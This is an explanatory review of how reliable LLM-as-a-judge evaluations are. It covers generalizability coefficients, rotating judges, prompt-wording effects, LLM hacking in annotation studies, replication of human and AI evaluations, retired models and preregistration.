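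$$\frac{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072}{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108} = 0.93$$

The figure is correct for the claim that this judge with this prompt would give similar scores again. To claim with the same reliability that other judges and prompt wordings would also give similar scores, a study needs about three prompts and three judges.

### Judges as a sample or as a fixed set

These coefficients are for a claim about any acceptable judge, which treats the judges as random. For a claim about these three judges alone, they are fixed, and the answer-by-judge component, divided by the number of judges, moves from the error to the signal. For four prompts and three judges, the coefficient rises from 0.93 to 0.98:

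$$\frac{1.089 + 0.154/3}{1.089 + 0.154/3 + 0.028} = 0.98$$

A company that will always use the same judge can reasonably report the higher coefficient, which would be 0.84 instead of 0.74 with one prompt and one run. Both coefficients come from the same scores, but the higher one supports a claim about that judge only. A paper about "AI judges" can't use it, because its readers will use other models.

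Neither version detects a bias that all the judges share. The length bonus in Kishore's data (0.23 points per standard deviation) made the answers look more different from one another, which increased the variance that counts as signal to 1.089 for the judges, compared with 0.871 for the human raters. The bonus explains nearly all of that gap because it adds its own variance (0.23², or 0.05) and, since people also tended to prefer longer answers, twice its covariance with the human scores (about 0.17). The length bias raised the coefficient for a single configuration to 0.74, from the 0.69 it would have been with the human variance as the signal and the same error.

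### Why more questions can't replace a second judge

Most people use judges to compare AI systems, so the object of measurement is the system and the questions become a facet. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out what this means for benchmarks. With n_i items, n_j judges and n_r runs, the relative error is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

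The second term, the interaction of system and judge, doesn't contain the number of items. If a judge likes one system's style, it will probably still like it on the thousandth question. With a single judge and an unlimited number of items, the other three terms vanish, and the coefficient approaches a ceiling:

$$E\rho^2 \to \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

To measure the ceiling, Anand had nine judges score 42 systems (14 models, each under three prompt configurations) from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench questions, the system component was 0.044 and the ceiling was 0.60, which implies a system-by-judge component of about 0.029. Readers can use the published figures to calculate the coefficient for other designs with one run each.

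| Items | 1 judge | 2 judges | 5 judges | 25 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Two judges with 30 items are about as reliable as one judge with any number of items. Anand concludes that researchers should add judges before items, and that MT-Bench would need 25 judges to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional threshold. But that figure is for 30 items, and with so few, even unlimited judges couldn't get past 0.82. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, five judges would be enough. Anand's own calculation of the best way to divide 1,080 calls also uses many items (108, with ten judges and one run).

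The ceiling depends on which judges count as acceptable. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate that Anand accessed through another provider. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.80 for MT-Bench, 0.83 for AlpacaEval 2 and 0.92 for Arena-Hard. The instructions matter about as much. MT-Bench's own template, with a ten-point scale and reference answers for some questions, raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 on the same systems, items and judges.

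In pairwise judging, the ceiling almost disappeared (0.986). Anand goes too far in concluding that one judge is enough if researchers balance the order of the answers. The result comes from 11 systems and only four judges, which is little evidence of how much judges in general differ. In Han and Kim's preregistered test, which also used pairwise judging in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked nine systems almost as the voters did, while GPT-6 Luna's ranking was close to random.

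Anand also calculated the smallest difference between two systems that can be distinguished from noise, which is 1.96 times the square root of twice the relative error. For one judge and 80 MT-Bench items, it is 0.54 points out of 5. The median of 17 MT-Bench improvements Anand collected from published papers was 0.17 points, and none reached 0.54. That threshold applies to claims that judges in general would rate a new system higher. For a claim about one fixed judge, the system-by-judge term drops out and the threshold falls to about 0.25. More than half of the improvements would still be too small, though Anand's scoring instructions differed from the ones those papers used.

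Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this problem because they usually reflect only the choice of items. In Anand's data, they were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Using Chatbot Arena data, Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that such 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the sample grows. Adding items narrows the interval around the result for one judge and one prompt, but that result may differ from the average over all acceptable judges and prompts.

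### Rotating the judges

Using several judges can take no more scoring than using one. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) suggest assigning the questions to the judges in turn. With five judges and 80 questions, each judge scores 16 of every system's answers, so each system gets the same mix of strict and lenient judges.

In one test, five models answered the MT-Bench questions ten times and then scored all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. Variance components were estimated separately for each model.

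| Model being scored | Questions | Repeated answers | Judges | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.947 | 1.486 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.503 | 1.130 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.564 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.830 |

Averaging over 80 questions divides every variance component by 80 except the one for judges. With a single judge, the choice of judge therefore accounts for more than 94% of the variance in each model's final score.

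That percentage overstates the risk to rankings. If one judge scores all the models, its strictness lowers all their scores together and does not change their order. In the published averages, about 61% of the judge variance is this common strictness, and the other 39% is the interaction of judge and model, which can change the order. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support, judges are also by far the largest source of variance, yet four of the five ranked the models identically.

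The interaction is still large on MT-Bench. Anand's formula, applied to the same averages, gives a single-judge ceiling of about 0.57, or 0.77 without Qwen as a judge. Qwen hardly distinguished between the models, scoring all five between 7.87 and 8.02. Both ceilings are rough because there are only five models, but they too show how much one weak judge can lower the ceiling.

Zhu and colleagues then compared ways of using five judge calls per question. They checked how well each reproduced the whole panel's ranking and how often it put a different model first.

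| How the five calls are used | Kendall's tau with the panel's ranking | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.66 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.92 | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 0.94 | 27% |
| Judges in rotation | 0.96 | 20% |

With 50 calls per question, rotating the judges put a different model first than the panel's average did in 0.2% of trials, while using a single judge did so in about half. Many of these differences would matter little in practice, because the top three models were within 0.14 points of one another. The panel's average is also a questionable standard, since it includes Qwen's almost uniform scores and each model's scores for itself. The researchers note that rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

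### Essays and the choice of task

Educational researchers have used generalizability theory to compare AI judges with human examiners. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) used 120 essays from 30 learners of Chinese, each of whom narrated two picture stories and answered two emails. Two trained examiners and seven AI models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every essay from 0 to 6.

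With two raters and two tasks of each type, the coefficient was 0.81 for the examiners and 0.71 for the models. The choice of task made a bigger difference. In the AI scores for emails, the component for students was 0.345 and the student-by-task component was 0.433, because students who did well on one email often did worse on the other. One AI rater has a coefficient of 0.65 for a claim about one particular email, where both components count as signal, and 0.29 for a claim about a student's ability to write emails. For one examiner, the figures are 0.85 and 0.54.

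Agreement between raters on a single task is therefore a poor guide to how reliably the test measures a skill, whoever does the rating. The models in this study are old, and four of the seven came from OpenAI, so the gap between people and AI may have changed since.

### How much the wording of the prompt matters

The effect of a prompt's wording is hard to estimate because random variation between runs can be mistaken for it. To separate the two, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs of answers under 48 wordings of the same instructions, with each pair shown in both orders. They ran each combination four times. They split the probability that two verdicts on a pair disagree into parts due to wording, order, their interaction and chance.

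At temperature 1, chance contributed 35.4 percentage points and wording 1.1. At temperature 0, chance contributed 0.6 points and wording 5.4. To see how this can happen, consider a judge that picks answer A with probability 60% under one wording and 40% under another. At temperature 1, random variation makes this difference hard to see. At temperature 0, the judge always picks A under the first wording and B under the second, so its verdicts are perfectly repeatable but depend completely on the wording.

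A simple comparison of the wordings would have missed the change. With K wordings and R calls per wording and order, chance inflates the apparent effect of wording by

$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{\text{call}}$$

where U_call is the part due to chance. At temperature 1 this comes to 4.3 points, which brings the apparent effect to 5.5. At temperature 0 the apparent effect is also 5.5, nearly all of it real. Feng and colleagues found an increase again with new items and new wordings. It was smaller for another model, Gemma 4 31B.

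Prompt wording matters less in some studies than in others. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies as a sample of those in common use and reports that they and their interactions account for little of the variance compared with other sources.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, took another approach. Item response theory is a way of analysing exams that estimates each student's ability together with the properties of each question. Here the answers take the place of the students, and four versions of the prompt take the place of the questions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The probability that answer j gets a score of at least k under prompt p is

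$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

An answer's quality θ_j is the same for all four prompts. Each prompt has its own thresholds β for how good an answer must be to get each score, and its own α, which measures how sharply the prompt separates good answers from bad ones.

None of the seven judges tested on text and images was acceptably consistent on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries but failed on coherence. Judges of images were much more sensitive to the changes. More detailed instructions often helped.

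However, their measure of consistency can miss a shift that affects all scores equally. It compares prompts by how much the estimated quality varies among answers with the same score. If a typing error in the prompt raised every score by one point, the same answers would still be grouped together, and the measure would hardly change. Such a shift would be serious for anyone using a fixed pass mark.

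### Coefficients that describe the answers

Choi and colleagues also report a reliability coefficient and treat a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model is fundamentally unable to judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that such a coefficient also depends on the answers being judged. If the answers are all about equally good, even an excellent judge will look unreliable.

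Zhu demonstrated the problem with three older statistics from exam research. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the right verdict on every point. The first statistic, KR-20, measures whether the points on a checklist tend to rank the answers alike. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for the right verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

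The other two statistics can be mistaken for estimates of how often the judge makes the right pass/fail decision. With a pass mark of five points, the judge was right 93% of the time, but the two statistics were 0.60 and 0.81 for its verdicts. Even for the correct verdicts, they were only 0.54 and 0.78. Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic for the correct verdicts as well. If the values are similar, the statistic shows little about the judge.

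The generalisability coefficient has the same weakness, because the variance between the objects is in its numerator. When Anand kept only ten frontier models, the share of variance due to systems on MT-Bench fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. A coefficient calculated from a mixture of old and new models therefore doesn't apply to a comparison of only the best ones. If a paper also reports the variance components, readers can recalculate the coefficient for their own case.

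Variance components have their own problem, which is that a few judges or prompts give very imprecise estimates. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed effects, the standard error of a variance estimated from k levels is roughly the variance itself times

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k-1}}$$

With three wordings, the standard error of the estimated variance between wordings is about 100% of the variance itself. Zhu's simulations of a study with three wordings gave a similar result: for a judge that never varied under a given wording, the estimates averaged 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.183. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, but even ten leave a standard error of 47%, and reducing it to 25% takes 33.

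### What this means for claims about bias

The theory applies to a bias in the same way as to a score. Suppose researchers measure a length bias with J judges, Q prompts and n items, and want the average over all acceptable judges and prompts. Leaving aside the choice of items, the variance of their estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_J}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_Q}{Q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{JQ}}{JQ} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{JQn}$$

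where the first three components describe how the bias itself varies with the judge, the prompt and their combination. With only one prompt, as in Norman and colleagues' study, the second term never shrinks, however many judges and items there are. The variation between prompts can be large, as when renaming the assistants reversed Claude-v1's position bias.

Psychologists had this argument long before there were AI judges. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised studies that showed people a small set of words, found a difference and drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics allowed for the choice of people but treated the words as fixed, as if they were the whole language. The difference could have come from a few unusual words, and testing more people on the same words would only have made it look more certain.

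Clark's solution was to treat both people and words as random. If F₁ is the usual test statistic calculated across people and F₂ the one calculated across words, a conservative combined test uses

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

F values of 9 and 6 would each be statistically significant in a typical experiment, but combining them gives 3.6, which usually isn't. A study that tests thousands of items on three judges can't support a conclusion about AI judges in general if it allows for the choice of items but not for the choice of judges.

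A study can estimate the average self-preference across judges more precisely than the self-preference of a judge it didn't test. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight judges ranked their own medical answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, with individual effects from 0.32 to 2.94. If the eight were independent draws from a larger population of judges, the 95% interval for the average would be about 0.5 to 2.0. The interval for one further judge would be much wider, from −1.0 to 3.5, because it also includes the spread between judges. Someone choosing a judge needs the second interval, so a study should report the spread as well as the average.

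The eight judges aren't independent, though, because they are pairs from four companies and the two judges in each pair had similar effects. The company averages were 2.58 for OpenAI, 0.96 for Google, 0.81 for Anthropic and 0.53 for Qwen. Treating these four averages as the sample widens the interval for the overall average to between −0.3 and 2.7, which includes zero. This interval is crude because it is based on only four values, one of them far above the rest, and all eight effects were positive. Still, by this calculation the eight judges provide about as much evidence as four independent ones.

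In Anand's test of five open-weight judges, models from different families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as models from the same family. Choosing judges from different families helps, but Kohli's panel showed that it doesn't make them independent. At that panel's average error correlation of 0.39, an unlimited number of judges would equal only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39), and five would equal nearly two. Kohli measured errors in single verdicts, so the limit for estimates of bias may differ.

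## How studies of AI judges are replicated

Repeating a study with other judges and prompts can show whether its result depends on the choice of judge or prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Model Hacking* for 37 annotation tasks from published social science research. In annotation, a model reads one text and assigns a label, much as a judge does in pointwise scoring. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of hypothesis tests. The researchers use the term "LLM hacking" for cases where the choice of model, prompt or settings produces a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it.

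### 2,361 hypotheses

Eighteen models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, labelled the texts at temperature 0, with five to seven prompts per task. The researchers then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt.

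The researchers treated the result from human labels as the truth. They removed texts on which annotators disagreed to make these labels more reliable, but for many tasks only one person had labelled each text. "No effect" means only that the human labels gave a p value above 0.05, and a test on other texts might have found an effect.

The study distinguishes four errors:

- Type I: the model's labels show a significant difference where the human labels show none.
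- Type II: the model's labels miss a difference that the human labels show.
- Type S: both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- Type M: both show a difference in the same direction, but its size is wrong.

The overall risk combines the first three:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{Type I} + \text{Type II} + \text{Type S}}{2}$$

The 31% is therefore an expected error rate that assumes half of the tested hypotheses are true, not a count of wrong conclusions.

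| Labels from | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Random choice | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

Larger models did better, but going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the risk by only five points. All 18 models are now old, so the figures may be too high for current ones.

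Random labels produced far fewer false positives than any model did, because random mistakes hide differences between groups. A model creates false differences when it makes more mistakes in one group than in the other. Suppose 30% of the posts on each of two forums are complaints, and a model labels 1,000 posts from each. It finds 95% of the complaints on both forums, but wrongly flags 5% of the other posts on the first forum and 12% on the second. Its labels would show 32.0% complaints on the first forum and 36.9% on the second, a statistically significant difference, although at least 90% of the labels are correct on each forum. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that models differ in where they make mistakes, so the estimated effect depends on which model does the labelling.

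The risk could be high even when the models were accurate. One task had an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 96% and a risk of 16%, and another had an F1 score of 93% and a risk of 50%. The risk was lower for larger effects and highest for borderline ones. When the human labels gave a p value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive almost 70% of the time. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since changing a few labels can move such a result across the threshold. But random changes would do so at most about half the time, so the models' mistakes must often have exaggerated the difference.

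### Choosing the answer by choosing the prompt

For 94.4% of the hypotheses without an effect, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result. For 68.3% of the real effects, at least one combination gave a significant result in the wrong direction. A dishonest researcher could therefore appear to support almost any claim, though this takes at least 90 combinations, some with very weak models.

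With only the seven best models, at least one combination gave a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses without an effect. For the other 30% or so, none of the 35 or more combinations did. If the combinations had erred independently at the average rate of 27%, nearly every hypothesis would have had at least one false positive. The errors of good models therefore cluster on the same hypotheses, so trying several models will miss some errors.

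Baumann and colleagues report that prompt choices account for less than 1% of the variance that their statistical model explains. A prompt's wording could still affect the results, because the statistical model explains only 15% of the total variance and its prompt variables cover whether a prompt was detailed and included examples, but not how it was worded.

### Which remedies worked

The researchers tested 21 remedies, all of which use a sample of human labels. The simplest was to discard the model's labels and analyse only the human sample. With 100 human labels, this reduced false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when human and model labels were mixed without correction. With 1,000, it had the lowest overall risk of any remedy, about 20%. The human labels are correct by definition here, so that 20% comes entirely from using a smaller sample, and the models' 31% is only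 about 11 percentage points higher.

Two correction methods based on the same principle as prediction-powered inference also reduced false positives, one of them to the usual 5%, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than uncorrected mixing did. Choosing the model that did best on the human sample reduced the risk by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

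### Five kinds of replication

Researchers use the word "replication" for several procedures, which test different things.

| Procedure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the results from archived verdicts | Whether the conclusions follow from the verdicts | Whether the judge would give those verdicts again |
| Rerun the same code on the same model | How much noise and drift affect the result | Whether other judges would agree |
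| Rerun the study with another judge | Whether the result depends on the judge | Which judge is right |
| Add a control to the old design | Whether the original explanation is correct | Whether the result holds for other material |
| Test the claim on new items or in another language | Whether the claim holds more generally | What caused a failure: the judge, the items or the translation |

Recomputing takes the fewest resources and can still overturn a result. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how consistently eight models described the structure of a prompt, then audited the study. Some combinations of model and prompt had been measured in more than one round. When Sarkar gave priority to the round with the larger budget, repeated runs matched perfectly in 27.6% of cases. Giving priority to the earliest round, which is also reasonable, lowered this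 to 20.5% and changed the rank of three models. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, the last-place model kept its rank in 99% of samples, while the top two each kept theirs in only 68%.

Adding a control can reveal a mistake that an exact rerun would repeat, as it did in the rerun of four self-preference studies.

### Retired models

Repeating a study with the same code also requires the same model. If the model runs only on its provider's servers, nobody else can run it after the provider withdraws it, even with the exact prompts, settings and version number. Researchers who send the prompts to its successor are testing a different judge.

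Four of Sarkar's eight models disappeared from the service within ten weeks of the measurements, as did six others that the study had tried or considered. These are open models, which anyone with the right hardware can run elsewhere, so Sarkar's conclusion that the study can no longer be run is slightly too strong. When a company withdraws a closed model, outside researchers lose access to it permanently. Sarkar notes that after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, two researchers could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study.

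*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) reports that most obstacles to reproducing such studies were familiar ones, such as missing files and poor documentation. Retired models were the only obstacle specific to language models. Model retirement may also be a widespread problem in medicine. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports that a review found over 4,600 studies of language models in clinical medicine, and that about 66% of the models they evaluated were ChatGPT or related OpenAI models.

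Kishore recommends using open models where possible. For other models, Kishore recommends recording version identifiers and access dates and archiving the raw outputs so that others can check the analysis. Sarkar could reanalyse the study only because 293 raw outputs had survived. Archived outputs can't, however, show how the model would respond to a new prompt.

### Preregistration when reruns are cheap

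Preregistration normally works because researchers can't adjust their plans to data that don't exist yet. With an AI judge, they can try many prompts in an afternoon and preregister the one that gives the result they want. If there is no real effect and each of 20 prompts independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the final analysis on a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers first settle their prompts and analysis on current models and register them, together with a rule for which future models are eligible. They must also register what counts as a valid output and when they will give up on a model that produces too many invalid ones. They then use the first eligible model to come out.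 A researcher who accepted models from four large companies would have waited about two weeks on average.

One study tested whether hacks, meaning combinations of prompts and settings that produce a false finding with one model, also work on the next model. It used two questions with known answers: how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories (about half the time). A hack counted as successful if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Across 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings, 74% of the successful hacks in the first task and 73% in the second failed on the next model. In the preregistered part of the experiment, six of seven failed.

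The food-diary result is weaker evidence about prompts than it seems. With 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% in about 31% of trials. In the published table, 44 of 184 valid results (24%) reached it. A configuration that reached it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, so a successful hack was hardly more likely than average to succeed again. Only two results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. The experiment mostly shows that lucky results tend not to repeat. That is a good reason to test on a new model, but it doesn't show what would happen with a prompt that reliably misleads many models. The peer reviews provide better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11 to 13 of them as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, and the next models to give valid answers labelled none.

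Ordinary preregistration is still useful with existing models if the researchers are honest, since it stops them from changing a threshold after seeing the results. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every combination of model and prompt and reporting all the results. Researchers may still deviate from the plan, as Han and Kim did when they dropped a judge, but readers can see the change. Preregistration does not make three judges representative of all judges or fix a bad measure. If researchers preregister a comparison in which one system's answers always come first, position bias will still distort the result.

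### Spelling mistakes that look like bias

A bad measure can also replicate very well. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied judges that look for social bias in text, such as stereotypes about age or religion. This is different from a judge's own bias towards certain answers. The texts were 3,822 responses to questions like "Who lacked the stamina?" about two named people. The judge decided whether each response pointed to one person, the other or neither, and a response that pointed to either person counted as biased. The researchers then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and asked the judge again.

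| Judge | Neutral verdict became "biased" | "Biased" verdict became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

With Llama as the judge, the share of "biased" responses rose from about 45% to 51%, although their content had not changed. Someone who used Llama to compare edited articles with hastily typed forum posts could therefore find more bias in the posts even if their content was no more biased.

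Repeating the study with Llama would not expose the problem, because Llama's verdicts shift in the same direction each time. Ryu and colleagues combined typing errors with informal spelling and missing punctuation, using four different sets of random changes. In each set, between 253 and 288 neutral verdicts became "biased", and at most four "biased" verdicts became neutral. Switching to GPT-5.4 would expose the problem, because its verdicts changed about equally often in both directions. An easier precaution is to add spelling mistakes to a sample of texts before the study and check that the verdicts stay the same.

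The researchers did not check whether the new verdicts matched the stereotype or whether the original ones were correct. A judge may have matched a misspelt name to the wrong option. That would make the measure no more trustworthy, but the problem would be errors in reading names rather than a tendency to find stereotypes.

### How well human evaluations replicate

AI judges are usually measured against human ratings, but those don't always replicate either. In the ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries repeated earlier human evaluations of language technology with new raters. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) reported that only 13% of the papers considered for the project were practical to repeat and had enough information available, and that they found flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected.

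*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) brings together results for 26 sets of ratings, each covering one quality such as fluency or informativeness. It measures the difference between original and repeated scores with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. The paper classes values up to about 10 as good, values up to about 30 as medium and higher values as poor. Eight of the 26 sets had good values, 13 medium and five poor.

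A conclusion can still hold when the value is medium. In one study of questions and answers for children's stories, the main system's readability score fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5, but the three systems stayed in the same order. In the 2025 round, five of eight reproductions kept the original order of all systems. One of the other three ranked the original winner last. In another, two raters checked scientific definitions for errors, and the share of one system's definitions with errors rose from 16% to 57%.

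Individual reports are similarly mixed. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, confirmed the main conclusions of a study on explanations for fact-checking. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce ratings of fluency, but they had limited information about the original study and no access to its pool of participants. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) reports some discrepancies even with identical data, guidelines and interface, though the main claims held.

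These reproductions used new raters, so they are best compared to repeating a study with a different AI judge. Sending the same requests to the same judge is more like asking the same people twice. Evaluations with more human raters tended to replicate better, probably because individual differences average out.

Belz and colleagues also used AI judges to check the three experiments in which human results conflicted. The AI judges agreed with the original study in two cases and gave no clear answer in the third. The researchers consider a human result more likely to be right if several AI judges agree with it and with one another. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI judges often make the same mistakes, as the nine in Kohli's panel did.
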